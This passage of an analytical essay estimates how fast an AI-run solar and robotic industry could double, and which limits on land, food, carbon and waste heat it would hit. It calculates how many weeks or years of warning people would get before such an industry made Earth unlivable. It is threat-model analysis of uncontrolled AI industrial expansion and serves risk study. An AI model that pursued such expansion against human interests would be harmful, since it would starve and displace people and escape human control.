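with g in units per day. The growth rate is also 1 divided by the payback time, and trial and error finds the value that fits both conditions. At g = 0.0536, the payback time is 10.4 + 8.3 = 18.7 days, and 1 ÷ 18.7 is 0.0536. The doubling time is 0.693 × 18.7, or 13 days.

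Lags raise the doubling time a little more, to 16 days. As in the economic models, energy committed before a plant or panel starts working must be multiplied by e^(g × lag). Processing the materials for the grid takes only 2.4 days on average, weighted by energy. Copper refining takes a week, but copper accounts for little of the energy. A panel field finished at sunset has to wait until morning to start working. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and aluminium smelters up to five, because a cold furnace lining cracks if it heats up too fast.

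| Costs counted (1,000 km, with storage) | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy in the grid only | 7 days |
| Plus lightweight factories | 13 days |
| Plus lags | 16 days |
| Today's factories instead, no lags | 32 days |

The lightweight factories are the weakest part of the estimate. Binder had the AI model Claude work out the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and estimate the construction times. Most of these plants have breakeven times one to six times shorter than comparable US industries, and the breakeven time for trucks is 19 times shorter. As a check, Binder also used the capital requirements of present-day industry for the whole supply chain (last row), and the doubling time was still only about a month.

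Construction in two to three weeks is also very optimistic, since Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. If every plant took that long and builders used energy at a steady rate, the same equations would give a doubling time of about a month with Binder's lightweight plants, or roughly two months with today's heavier factories.

Moving and storing materials between steps would add further delays. Most of the energy passes through two or three transfers between the mine and the finished field, so ten days per transfer would add a lag of about 25 days. For the grid alone, this would raise the doubling time from 7 days to 18. With factories included, Binder finds doubling times between about ten days and a month, even if every transfer takes twelve days. This range covers systems with and without storage, at distances of zero and 1,000 kilometres. He expects AI to cut most transfer delays to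 less than a day.

### Scarce elements

The design also uses some rare elements, each of which would run short at a different system size. *Part 4* gives the mass of each element the system needs. Comparing these masses with known reserves (deposits that companies could mine profitably today) shows how large the system could grow before it used them up.

| Element | Size at which reserves run out | Doublings from today's energy use |
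|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 60 TW | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |

The perovskite layers contain both cesium and iodine. Seawater contains vastly more iodine than the reserves do, but extracting it takes more energy. The system needs about 0.09 grams of iodine per watt, so even if extraction took 1,000 MJ per kilogram, thirteen times as much as aluminium takes now, the payback time would rise by only a day. Binder identifies no comparable source of cesium, but thinks that perovskites without it should work.

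Copper would run short sooner than he suggests. By his own figures, the system would use up all known copper resources, including deposits too poor to mine profitably now, at about 1,700 TW. Panels would then cover less than 30% of the land, whereas he writes that copper would run short only after they covered most of it. Growth beyond 1,700 TW would require redesigned converters and cables, probably made with aluminium, which would make them bulkier.

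Replacing panels after their one-year lifetime would add little to these requirements during fast growth. At 16 days per doubling, the system would double about 23 times in a year, so year-old panels would be a negligible part of the total. Once growth stopped, industry would have to rebuild the entire system every year and recover the scarce elements from the old panels.

### Robots, chips and unproven parts

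An industry that ran on this power system could not sustain a doubling time shorter than about nine days if it used all its power on site, or about 16 days if the power had to travel 1,000 kilometres. Whether it could double nearly that fast depends on everything else it has to build.

In Binder's input-output model, which assumes present machinery, setting the cost of energy to zero raised the growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limited growth. The payback time of a single sector can therefore be a very loose guide to how fast the whole industry could double. In the same model, machine tool makers produce enough tools to replace their own in 29 days, which would allow doubling every three weeks if tools were all they needed. But they also need buildings, trucks and furnaces, and the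 industries that make those need more of the same.

Engineers could redesign these machines to be light and short-lived too, and Binder doubts that mining or smelting would slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, because they have much longer supply chains and he finds it harder to work out from basic physics how fast factories could make them. Robots, for example, need precision gears, which Denain and Rivière identified as the scarcest robot parts, while plastic films and aluminium cables contain no comparable part.

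A commenter on Forethought's note proposed a rough way to include all the machines, which is to divide the energy needed to make a kilogram of machinery by the power that kilogram uses. The commenter put the first at about 100 MJ and the second at 1 to 10 watts, and concluded that industry would take several months to a year to double. Those figures actually give a wider range, from 116 days at 10 watts to more than three years at 1 watt. Doubling in 16 days would require about 50 watts per kilogram. Feynman's Autofac would draw 60, but nobody has shown that such a small workshop could make all its own parts.

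The power system also depends on unproven parts. No manufacturer yet mass-produces panels with two perovskite layers. The battery needs a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but a year of continuous operation is 8,760 hours. If that catalyst failed, the design could still work with a simpler one, which would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%. If the panels lasted three months instead of a year, they would still generate as much energy as it took to make them, but an industry that doubled more slowly would use much more of its output to replace them.

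AI might develop these parts quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but acknowledges that some experiments can't go much faster. One example is testing whether a plastic panel survives a year outdoors, although laboratories can speed up some of the aging with heat and strong light.

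Few people have attempted such calculations. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more engineering studies that state what AI they assume, and names Binder's solar system as the only public example its authors could think of. His equations are easy to check, but independent engineers still need to review his list of materials and factory designs.

Binder appears not to have published a fifth part by early October 2026. His August essay went back to assuming only present technology, so he wrote of doubling every year rather than every few weeks. He said this assumption would fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then greatly outnumber human ones. But he did not estimate how fast factories could make robots or chips with better technology. His best-supported estimate for industry as a whole is still a doubling time of four to eight months, based on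 methods that exist or once existed.

### Algae, flies and rats

Living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. In good conditions, the fastest algae double every couple of hours. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, according to measurements cited in the discussion of Forethought's note. Davidson and Hadshar preferred to compare robots with animals that have brains, because a machine that rebuilds an economy has to respond to its surroundings. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

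These examples show that complicated physical systems can copy themselves in days. Davidson and Hadshar also suggested that days or weeks might be the fastest robots could ever double. A commenter objected that evolution sets no such limit, just as the speed of a cheetah sets no limit on the speed of a car. The objection is right because natural selection favors organisms that survive and leave offspring, and it has never acted on most of the materials and designs available to engineers.

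But organisms avoid most of the work that industry has to do. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. The commenter who estimated industry's energy use estimates that turning such food into body mass takes about 1 MJ per kilogram, compared with 100 for making machinery. In self-replicating factory terms, flies and rats have very low closure, like the first Autofacs.

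Duckweed is a stronger example because it makes its own food from sunlight, water and air. It grows fast for much the same reasons as Binder's panel. It is flat and thin, nearly all of it collects light, and it has no trunk or branches to support. It also absorbs minerals already dissolved in water, while industry has to dig up rock, crush it and separate the metals.

More importantly, duckweed can't do industrial work such as running a steel mill. Binder points out that algae do not generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances, and no organism makes machine tools. Biology shows that a system can copy itself in days if it only has to make more of itself out of convenient materials, but it offers no example of a system that also makes generators, motors and chips.

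Another commenter proposed using biology to build the first robots. Engineered organisms the size of fruit flies would multiply in days, then merge and metamorphose into large bodies that could build ordinary factories. Nobody knows how to make such organisms, and they would need enormous amounts of food. If they worked, they could relieve an early shortage of robots. The factories they built would still need metal and power, so industry's long-run doubling time would depend on the same constraints.

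### Nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to end with nanotechnology, meaning molecular-scale machines that could assemble many kinds of larger objects. They argue that smaller machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface per kilogram through which to take in materials. Some readers of their note expect a superintelligent AI to develop such machines within days and skip ordinary robots, but they gave no design from which to calculate a doubling time. General-purpose machines of this kind remain hypothetical.

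Binder left nanotechnological machines out of his main estimate, but the physical limits he describes still apply to them. They can't make a wire conduct better than its material allows, or store more energy in a battery than its chemical bonds can hold. If a nanotechnological industry stored power overnight and moved it over long distances, its energy supply would still take weeks to double.

Robotic industry could double faster by using all its solar power on site during the day. Its shortest possible doubling time would then depend mainly on how thin the panels could be. Binder's system without storage or transmission would double in 2.3 days if its factories took no energy to build. If every material also took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, the doubling time would be a little under a day. Real machines would use more than that minimum, and building their equipment would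 also take energy. Binder concludes that energy requirements alone can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

Small size would help less once the machines covered the ground. A single microscopic machine in open air can easily absorb light and shed heat, but machines in a thick pile shade and warm one another. Because only the top layer receives sunlight, further growth would require spreading over more land.

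## How large industry must become before people cannot live beside it

Most people would probably lose either their food or a bearable climate by the time industry used 14 to 400 times as much energy as the world uses now, which is four to nine doublings. Which limit comes first depends on what powers the industry and where it builds.

| Limit | Size of industry | Doublings from today's 19 TW | How firm |
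|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels take two-fifths of cropland, starting with farmland | 260 TW | 3.8 | Depends on where industry builds |
| Industry burns all known fossil fuel reserves, doubling every year | about 1,100 TW | about 6 | Depends on the doubling time |
| Solar panels take two-fifths of cropland, after filling the deserts | 1,400 TW | 6.2 | Depends on where industry builds |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | 3,700 TW | 7.6 | Within a factor of two |
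| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 TW | 8.3 | Firm for Binder's panel design |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C | 7,300 TW | 8.6 | Within a factor of two |

### Land and food

Crops cover about 16 million square kilometres, or 11% of Earth's land, and pasture covers about twice as much. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's thin panels would supply 640 TW, 34 times what the world uses now, if they covered an area equal to all cropland. His estimate of 6,000 TW for panels on all land is an upper limit, because a tenth of the land is under ice and many places get less sun than he assumes.

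People would go hungry well before they lost all their farmland. They eat a little over half of the calories they grow. Most of the rest feeds animals, and some becomes fuel. If everyone ate the crops directly, the world could lose about two-fifths of its cropland and still have as much food as now, provided countries shared what was left. More likely, the price of grain would rise and people in poor countries that import it would starve first. The world stores enough grain to last about four months.

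How large the industry is by then depends on where it puts its panels.

| Where the panels go | Share of all land covered when two-fifths of cropland is gone | Power | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland first | 4% | 260 TW | 3.8 |
| Deserts and other barren land first, then cropland | 23% | 1,400 TW | 6.2 |
| Evenly over all land | 40% | 2,400 TW | 7.0 |

An industry that expanded without regard for people would probably build on both desert and farmland, and reach the food limit after five or six doublings. Deserts are the obvious place to start because they are sunny and hardly anyone lives there. But long power lines take so much energy to build that a fast-growing industry would do better to put its solar panels next to its smelters, and its smelters near ore, ports and water. Many of those places are already farmland.

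Some people would have to leave much sooner. Panels on 1% of the land, an area about the size of Mongolia, would supply 60 TW, which is less than two doublings away. Anyone living on that land would lose their home, even though the rest of the world would still have its normal food supply.

Nuclear-powered industry would need much less land for energy, but it would still need mines and factories. Mines now cover about 100,000 square kilometres. If their area grew in proportion to output, they would cover as much land as crops do now after a little over seven doublings, or sooner if ores got poorer.

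### Carbon dioxide

Coal, oil and gas supply about 16 TW today, and burning them releases roughly 10 billion tons of carbon a year. If fossil fuel use kept doubling, the total amount burned after n doublings would be

carbon burned = 10 billion tons × doubling time in years ÷ 0.693 × (2^n − 1).

The warming depends mainly on this total. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material* (Smith, Nicholls and colleagues, 2021) gives a best estimate of 1.65 °C for every 1,000 billion tons of carbon, with a range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. If industry doubles every year, this gives the following results.

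| Doublings of fossil fuel use | Carbon burned (billion tons) | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.2 °C |
| 5 | 450 | 0.7 °C |
| 6 | 910 | 1.5 °C |
| 7 | 1,830 | 3.0 °C |
| 8 | 3,680 | 6.1 °C |

This warming would add to what people have already caused. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimated that at about 1.3 °C by 2019 in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

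Known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about 1,000 billion tons of carbon, mostly in coal, so industry would burn them all after about six annual doublings. Total warming would then be about 3 °C, which would do enormous damage but leave most of the planet habitable. The seventh and eighth doublings would be far more dangerous, and would require poorer deposits, which are harder to mine but contain several times as much carbon as the reserves.

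Faster growth makes carbon less of a problem at any given size, because the industry spends less time burning fuel before it reaches that size. If it doubled every month, it would release only about 75 billion tons of carbon over six doublings, adding little more than 0.1 °C of warming. The carbon limit therefore matters mostly for an industry that takes a year or more to double, or for one that stops growing and keeps burning coal.

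In Critch's scenario, companies also use up atmospheric oxygen. Burning a ton of carbon takes 2.7 tons of oxygen, so burning all known fossil fuel reserves would remove about 0.2% of the oxygen in the air, too little for anyone to notice.

### Heat from nuclear and fossil power

If industry runs on fusion, fission or fossil fuels, its waste heat adds to the heat Earth gets from the Sun. The planet warms until it radiates the extra power into space.

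Forster and colleagues' best estimate from the physics of the climate is that each degree of warming makes Earth lose 1.16 more watts per square metre. This number already includes feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps heat. Rounding it to 1.2 gives

warming = power ÷ (Earth's area × 1.2 watts per square metre per °C).

Earth's area is 510 million square kilometres, so adding one watt per square metre over the whole planet takes 510 TW, and warming it by 1 °C takes about 610 TW. The 19 TW of heat that people release today adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms Earth by 0.03 °C. An industry that released 6,000 TW would add 11.8 watts per square metre and warm Earth by about 10 °C once the climate settled.

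We can check this against the warming from carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.93 watts per square metre and eventually warms Earth by 3 °C. The heat from 6,000 TW equals three such doublings, so it would eventually warm Earth by 9 °C. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026), a theoretical derivation, also gets close to 3 °C per doubling.

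The estimate of 10 °C is uncertain. Forster and colleagues give a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which corresponds to 6 to 15 °C for 6,000 TW. They also expect Earth to get worse at shedding extra heat as it warms, so 10 °C is more likely too low than too high.

Fission plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity. To match the 6,000 TW of electricity from solar panels on all land, they would have to release 18,000 TW of heat, enough for nearly 30 °C of warming if the formula still held at that level.

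Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simpler formula. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre of sunlight and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C). If Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, then

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1].

Balbi and Lingam's formula gives only 3.5 °C of warming for 6,000 TW because it leaves out feedbacks, and they acknowledge that it probably underestimates the warming. In their formula, 6 °C of warming takes 10,400 TW instead of 3,700 TW, a difference of one and a half doublings.

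Their main conclusion is that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. This is correct for 6 °C of warming. They start in 1800, when the world used about 0.7 TW, and reaching 10,400 TW from there takes about 14 doublings. At 1% growth, each doubling takes about 70 years, for a total of about 970 years. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate, so it doesn't suggest that a faster-growing industry would be safe for centuries.

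They also calculate that a civilization would make its planet uninhabitable at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of the power a civilization uses. This looks like a mistake, because by their own definition of the scale that is only 300 to 1,000 TW, which in their formula warms Earth by less than 1 °C. They seem to have entered the range of sunlight a habitable planet can receive as a multiple of Earth's sunlight instead of in watts per square metre.

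### How much heat people can bear

A person sheds heat by sweating, which works only if the sweat can evaporate. The wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, combines heat and humidity into one number. Human skin is about 35 °C, and if the wet-bulb temperature is higher, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water overheats and dies within hours.

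Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated that some places would start to exceed this limit at about 7 °C of global warming, and that most of the areas where people now live would exceed it at 11 to 12 °C. Industry would have to release 7,300 TW of waste heat to cause 12 °C of warming, according to the waste-heat formula.

Later experiments suggest that people tolerate less heat. Researchers at Penn State University had healthy young adults do light activity in a heated chamber. In humid air, their body temperature began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C, and in hot, dry air the limit was lower still. Wet-bulb temperatures rise roughly as fast as the global average, so a limit four degrees lower would bring the same danger at about 8 °C of warming instead of 12. Industry would cause that much warming at 4,900 TW, about half a doubling earlier.

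Some people would survive at either threshold. They could use air conditioning as long as they had power, and northern Canada and Siberia would still be bearable at 12 °C of warming. Growing enough food would be harder. Balbi and Lingam cite a modelling study in which rapid warming of about 6 °C was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, because species that depend on one another die out together. Therefore, 6 °C, or 3,700 TW, seems a reasonable middle estimate of when waste heat would kill most people, though it could easily be off by one doubling in either direction.

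All life would be threatened at about 42 °C of warming, when Earth would start to lose its water to space. Without climate feedbacks, that much warming would take 88,000 TW of industrial heat, or 12 doublings. Feedbacks would lower that figure.

People living near the industry would suffer before the global average reached any of these levels. If a fusion-powered industry released 6,000 TW on a tenth of the land, each square metre there would give off 400 watts, twice the average sunlight at a sunny site. Wind would carry some of this heat into neighbouring regions.

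### Heat from solar panels

Solar power is different because the sunlight would have reached Earth anyway. But most panels are darker than the ground beneath them, and the extra sunlight they absorb warms the planet whether or not it first becomes electricity. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they use energy that would have reached Earth anyway. For solar, that would be true of a panel that reflected as much light as the ground.

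The extra heat from a panel is

extra heat = sunlight at the ground × (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects).

Suppose the ground receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, as in Binder's design, and reflects 25% of it, while a solar panel reflects 10%. A panel then absorbs 30 watts per square metre more than the ground would. Panels covering all land would absorb an extra 4,500 TW, or 8.8 watts per square metre averaged over the whole planet. But air and clouds would have kept perhaps a third of that light from returning to space even without the panels, so the net heating is about 6 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by about 5 °C.

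This is a rough figure. Bright desert sand can reflect 35% of sunlight, which would make the extra heat per panel two-thirds higher. Forests are nearly as dark as the panels, so replacing forest with panels would add very little heat in this way, although clearing the trees would release carbon dioxide.

Balbi and Lingam also have a formula for dark panels, but it gives about 20 watts per square metre for the same case. It applies the planet's overall reflectivity, 30%, to all the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Most of that reflection comes from clouds, which panels on the ground would not darken. The formula better fits a planet with a clear sky.

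Solar panels covering all land would therefore cause about half as much warming as 6,000 TW of heat from fusion. They would also leave no farmland, so a solar-powered industry would cause starvation before it made Earth too hot for people.

### How long the oceans delay the heat

Earth warms slowly because the oceans absorb most of the added heat, 91% of it in recent decades. Smith and colleagues describe a simple two-layer model in which the surface layer, mainly the upper ocean, needs 8.1 watts per square metre for a year to warm by 1 °C, and the deep ocean needs 110.

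If industry suddenly began releasing a constant 6,000 TW of heat, the surface would at first warm by almost 1.5 °C a year (11.8 ÷ 8.1). The warming would slow as more heat escaped to space and into the deep ocean. About half of the eventual 10 °C would occur within ten years, and most of the rest would take centuries.

A growing industry releases most of its heat in the last few doublings, so the oceans have had little time to respond. While the deep ocean is still cold, the warming at any moment is roughly

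warming so far = heating ÷ (8.1 × g + 1.2 + 0.84),

where the heating is in watts per square metre and g is the growth rate per year. The first term in the brackets is the heat that warms the surface layer, the second is what escapes to space, and the third is what passes into the deep ocean. The following table shows how much Earth would have warmed on the day industry reached 6,000 TW.

| Doubling time | Warming when industry reaches 6,000 TW |
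|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.5 °C |
| 2 years | 2.4 °C |
| 1 year | 1.5 °C |
| 1 month | 0.2 °C |

Earth's temperature would be a poor warning of the danger, because warming would lag behind the industry's growth. If the industry doubled every year, it could be large enough to eventually warm Earth by 10 °C when it had caused only 1.5 °C of warming. If it then stopped growing but kept running, Earth would warm by another degree over the next year. If it kept doubling, warming would pass 10 °C in less than three years.

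This delay protects land less than it protects the planet on average, because land warms faster than the sea and an industry built on land would release its heat there. Spread over all land, 6,000 TW is 40 watts per square metre, a fifth of the sunlight at a sunny site.

### A published countdown of six and a half years

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a much more alarming number in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warning that accumulated heat will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They assume that the world is 0.3 °C away from 1.5 °C of warming and that each degree takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, which leaves a margin of 1.42 × 10^23 joules. Earth now gains about 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so at that rate the margin would last 6.5 years.

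The arithmetic is right, but almost none of the heat Earth is gaining comes from AI. Earth is gaining 1.36 watts per square metre because greenhouse gases trap heat and the air contains less sunlight-reflecting pollution than it used to. All the energy people use adds 0.04 watts per square metre, about 3% of that. AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to figures quoted in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the effects of exponential growth in data centers. That is 0.05 TW, or 0.0001 watts per square metre, less than a ten-thousandth of what Earth is gaining. Zhu and Zhu themselves say that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's heat is currently minor.

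They also suggest that AI's heat could shorten the countdown to four or five years. This would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 TW from the first day, 11 to 23 times the world's energy use.

The calculation is also flawed because no single number describes how much heat it takes to warm Earth by one degree. In Smith and colleagues' model, the surface layer takes 1.3 × 10^23 joules per degree and the deep ocean about fourteen times as much. Zhu and Zhu's value lies in between and implies that Earth is now warming by 0.46 °C per decade, well above the recent rate of a little under 0.3 °C.

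The world may well pass 1.5 °C of warming within a few years, with or without AI, but that would not make Earth unlivable. The countdown is a rough forecast of greenhouse warming, so it can't be used to estimate how soon machines would crowd people out.

### Could industry boil the oceans?

People who discuss runaway AI sometimes say that its industry would boil the oceans. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water at an average temperature of about 4 °C. Heating all of it to 100 °C would take 5.4 × 10^26 joules, and turning it to steam would take another 3.2 × 10^27.

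The sunlight that reaches Earth in a year carries about 5.5 × 10^24 joules. If the oceans absorbed all of it and lost no heat to space, they would take about 100 years to reach boiling point and almost 700 years to boil away. To boil them away in ten years, an industry would have to release nearly 70 times as much power as Earth gets from the Sun. Solar panels on the ground could never supply that much. A fusion-powered industry could, but only after more than 19 doublings from today's energy use, and people would have died ten doublings earlier.

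*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" as the amount of waste heat that would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C, and calculates that energy use growing at 15% a year would reach it in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then.

The 15% growth rate is also misleading when applied to all energy use, because it is how fast AI's electricity use has been growing, and AI uses only 0.05 TW of the world's 19 TW. In 67 years at 15%, energy use grows about 22,000-fold. That would take AI's use to about 1,200 TW, which would warm Earth by about 2 °C. Applying the same growth to all 19 TW gives roughly 420,000 TW, more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth.

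## Calculating the warning time

The warning time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of times the industry doubles between the size at which people become alarmed and the size at which they can no longer live beside it. Physics helps a good deal in choosing the second size but very little in choosing the first.

### What counts as noticing

Supplying an automated industry with 3.6 TW would double the world's electricity generation. It would take about 90,000 square kilometres of Binder's thin solar panels, an area the size of Portugal. If the industry were doubling every year, world generation would have grown by a third over the previous year, compared with 3% in 2025. People could not miss growth that fast, but many might welcome it.

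Statisticians could spot the industry four doublings sooner, when it uses 0.22 TW. Electricity generation normally grows by about 0.11 TW a year, and an industry that doubles annually would add that much in the year it grew from 0.11 to 0.22 TW. At that size, though, it would probably look like another boom in data centers.

A later sign would be solar panels covering 1% of Earth's land, which would supply 60 TW. Many people would have lost their homes by then, so at least some of them would call the industry a threat.

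Food and land prices might alarm more people than energy statistics. In 2013 the economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated that turning about 5% of the world's staple-crop calories into ethanol would raise food prices by 20 to 30%. Covering 5% of cropland with solar panels might have a similar effect. If industry built on farmland first, it would cover that much at 32 TW, three doublings before food ran short. But if it filled the deserts first, food prices might hardly move until it used about 1,180 TW, a quarter of a doubling before the limit. Land prices could rise sooner, because buyers would bid for sites before anyone built on them.

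If the industry grew fast, yearly statistics would come too late to warn people. The Energy Institute published its figures for 2025 about half a year after the year ended. An industry that doubles every two weeks would double thirteen times over that period, enough to grow from 3.6 TW to well past what solar panels covering all land could supply. People would have to rely on satellites and grid operators, which can detect changes within a day.

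### The limit and the number of doublings

The limit should be the size at which people can't live beside the industry, which is well below the size at which growth becomes physically impossible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. That is 11.6 doublings, or roughly 57,000 TW, almost half of all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Using it as the limit for people would wrongly include three doublings that happen after panels have covered all the land.

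Panels on all land would supply 6,000 TW, which is 316 times today's 19 TW, or 8.3 doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* starts from 18 TW, which gives 8.4 doublings. Going from 1% of the land to 50% takes 5.6 doublings.

The table multiplies several such counts by three doubling times. One year is roughly what present methods allow, and six months would require the best methods that exist or once existed. Two weeks is close to the physical limit for the power supply alone.

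| People notice when | Limit | Doublings | 1 year each | 6 months each | 2 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry doubles world electricity (3.6 TW) | Panels on all land (6,000 TW) | 10.7 | 10.7 years | 5.4 years | 21 weeks |
| Industry doubles world electricity (3.6 TW) | Food runs short, deserts filled first (1,400 TW) | 8.6 | 8.6 years | 4.3 years | 17 weeks |
| Industry uses as much energy as the world does now (19 TW) | Panels on all land (6,000 TW) | 8.3 | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | 17 weeks |
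| Panels cover 1% of land (60 TW) | Panels on half the land (3,000 TW) | 5.6 | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 11 weeks |
| Panels cover 5% of cropland (32 TW) | Food runs short, farmland taken first (260 TW) | 3.0 | 3 years | 18 months | 6 weeks |
| Food prices rise after the deserts are full (1,180 TW) | Food runs short (1,400 TW) | 0.25 | 3 months | 6 weeks | 4 days |

With annual doubling, people would have years of warning in every row but the last. In that case, they wouldn't notice the industry until it reached 95% of its limit, and would have only four weeks.

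People who became alarmed at the start of the build-out, before electricity had doubled once, would have more time than the table shows. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes about four years because the economy must start by building the factories that make machines.

The two-week column puts deaths slightly too early. The world's grain stores would last about four months, long enough for eight more doublings, so panels could cover all the farmland before the grain ran out. But hoarding and the loss of roads and ports would cause hunger much sooner in some places.

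The oceans also delay the warming from waste heat. If a fusion-powered industry kept doubling every year, Earth would warm by 6 °C almost three years after the industry reached 3,700 TW.

### If each doubling is faster than the last

The price of many manufactured products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This pattern is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so their price halves after about three doublings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

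If robots and factories followed such a curve, and their prices fell because each one took less work and material to build, the same stock of machines could build copies faster. Halving the work per copy would double the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, expect the growth rate to double after one to five doublings of the robot stock.

If the doubling time shrinks smoothly in the three-doubling case, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three take 9.5, 7.5 and 6 months. The next table uses the same method for the 8.3 doublings from 19 TW to the output of panels covering all land.

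| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for all 8.3 doublings | Time for the last three |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate never changes | 8.3 years | 3 years |
| 5 | 5.3 years | 15 months |
| 3 | 4.1 years | 8.6 months |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 days |

Even the most extreme case takes two years, because the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, and so on. Acceleration shortens the warning mostly for people who notice late. Someone who becomes alarmed when industry is at an eighth of its limit has three years left if the growth rate is constant, but less than nine months if the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of industry.

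The curve can't continue forever. In the three-doubling case, the doubling times add up to less than five years no matter how many there are, so industry would become infinitely large in its fifth year. In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar find that the doubling time would fall below a day before the robots reached the number Earth could support. In their count, robots increase from 100,000 humanoids to 10^14, which takes thirty doublings. Over those doublings, the growth rate would double ten times, shortening a one-year doubling time by a factor of 1,024, to under nine hours.

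Industry can't double in hours because solar panels take too long to generate the energy used to make them. But if we measure growth by energy, industry might not reach this physical limit. If the doubling time halves every three doublings, 8.3 doublings would cut it from a year to 54 days, still more than three times Binder's limit of 16 days for a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres.

In the one-doubling case, industry would hit the 16-day limit after about five doublings. The total time would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1 years, but the last three doublings would take 48 days instead of 17.

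The curve implies smaller efficiency gains for old industries, because they have already produced so much. Humanoid robots are so new that doubling their yearly output soon doubles the number ever made. Steelmakers have already produced very roughly forty years' worth of steel at today's rate. If steel output doubled every year, it would take almost five years, and a nearly thirtyfold rise in output, to double the total ever made. Over 8.3 annual doublings of output, the total would double only 3.6 times. If efficiency doubles with every three doublings of the total, steelmaking would become a little more than twice as efficient, compared with nearly seven times for a product as new as the robots.

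Prices also fall for reasons that don't speed up replication. Some of the drop in solar prices came from cheaper labor and thinner profits, neither of which would matter in an industry that robots run for themselves. Forecasts based on solar prices are therefore a poor guide to how much faster a smelter could replicate.

A commenter on Forethought's note made the opposite objection, that a superintelligence should learn more from each doubling than people do. The commenter estimated that the cost of hardware now halves with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, and the cost of computer chips with every 0.2 doublings. Practice alone can hardly explain the figure for chips, since making just 15% more of them would have to halve their cost. Much of the fall in cost comes from research, which can continue while production stays flat. If AI did enough research, industry might switch to much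 faster methods before it had grown much.

### Fast machines before large-scale building

Suppose AI researchers spent several years designing machines that could double in two weeks, tested them on a small site and only then began building at scale. People would see little until the machines were already copying themselves at full speed. Machines that started with a thousandth of today's world electricity generation, about the output of a few large power stations, would need about 21 doublings, or 41 weeks, to cover all land with solar panels. People who noticed halfway through, when the machines had doubled world electricity generation, would have 21 weeks left.

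Waiting for such machines could be a good strategy for an owner who cared only about final size. An industry that doubles annually would grow eightfold during a three-year wait, but the fast machines would still reach the limit years earlier. However, nobody would know in advance whether the research would succeed. Meanwhile, competitors who built with existing methods would be earning money and gaining the factories and data the research depends on. Most companies would probably build and do research at the same time.

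Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses a case for weekly doubling times and divides the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots replicate on their own, and molecule-by-molecule manufacturing comes last. If the phases come in that order, people will have watched slower machines spread for some time before the fastest technology arrives.

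The warning would still end abruptly. For example, industry might double annually for three years, growing from 19 to 152 TW, and then switch to machines that double every 16 days. The remaining 5.3 doublings would take 12 weeks, giving people three years and three months in total. Anyone who extrapolated from the first three years would expect those last doublings to take another five years, more than twenty times too long.

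Switching to the new machines would take time. If they began as a thousandth of the industry and had to multiply on their own, they would need ten doublings, or more than five months, to match the old machines. They would catch up sooner if the old factories helped build them.

### Growth that people recognize late

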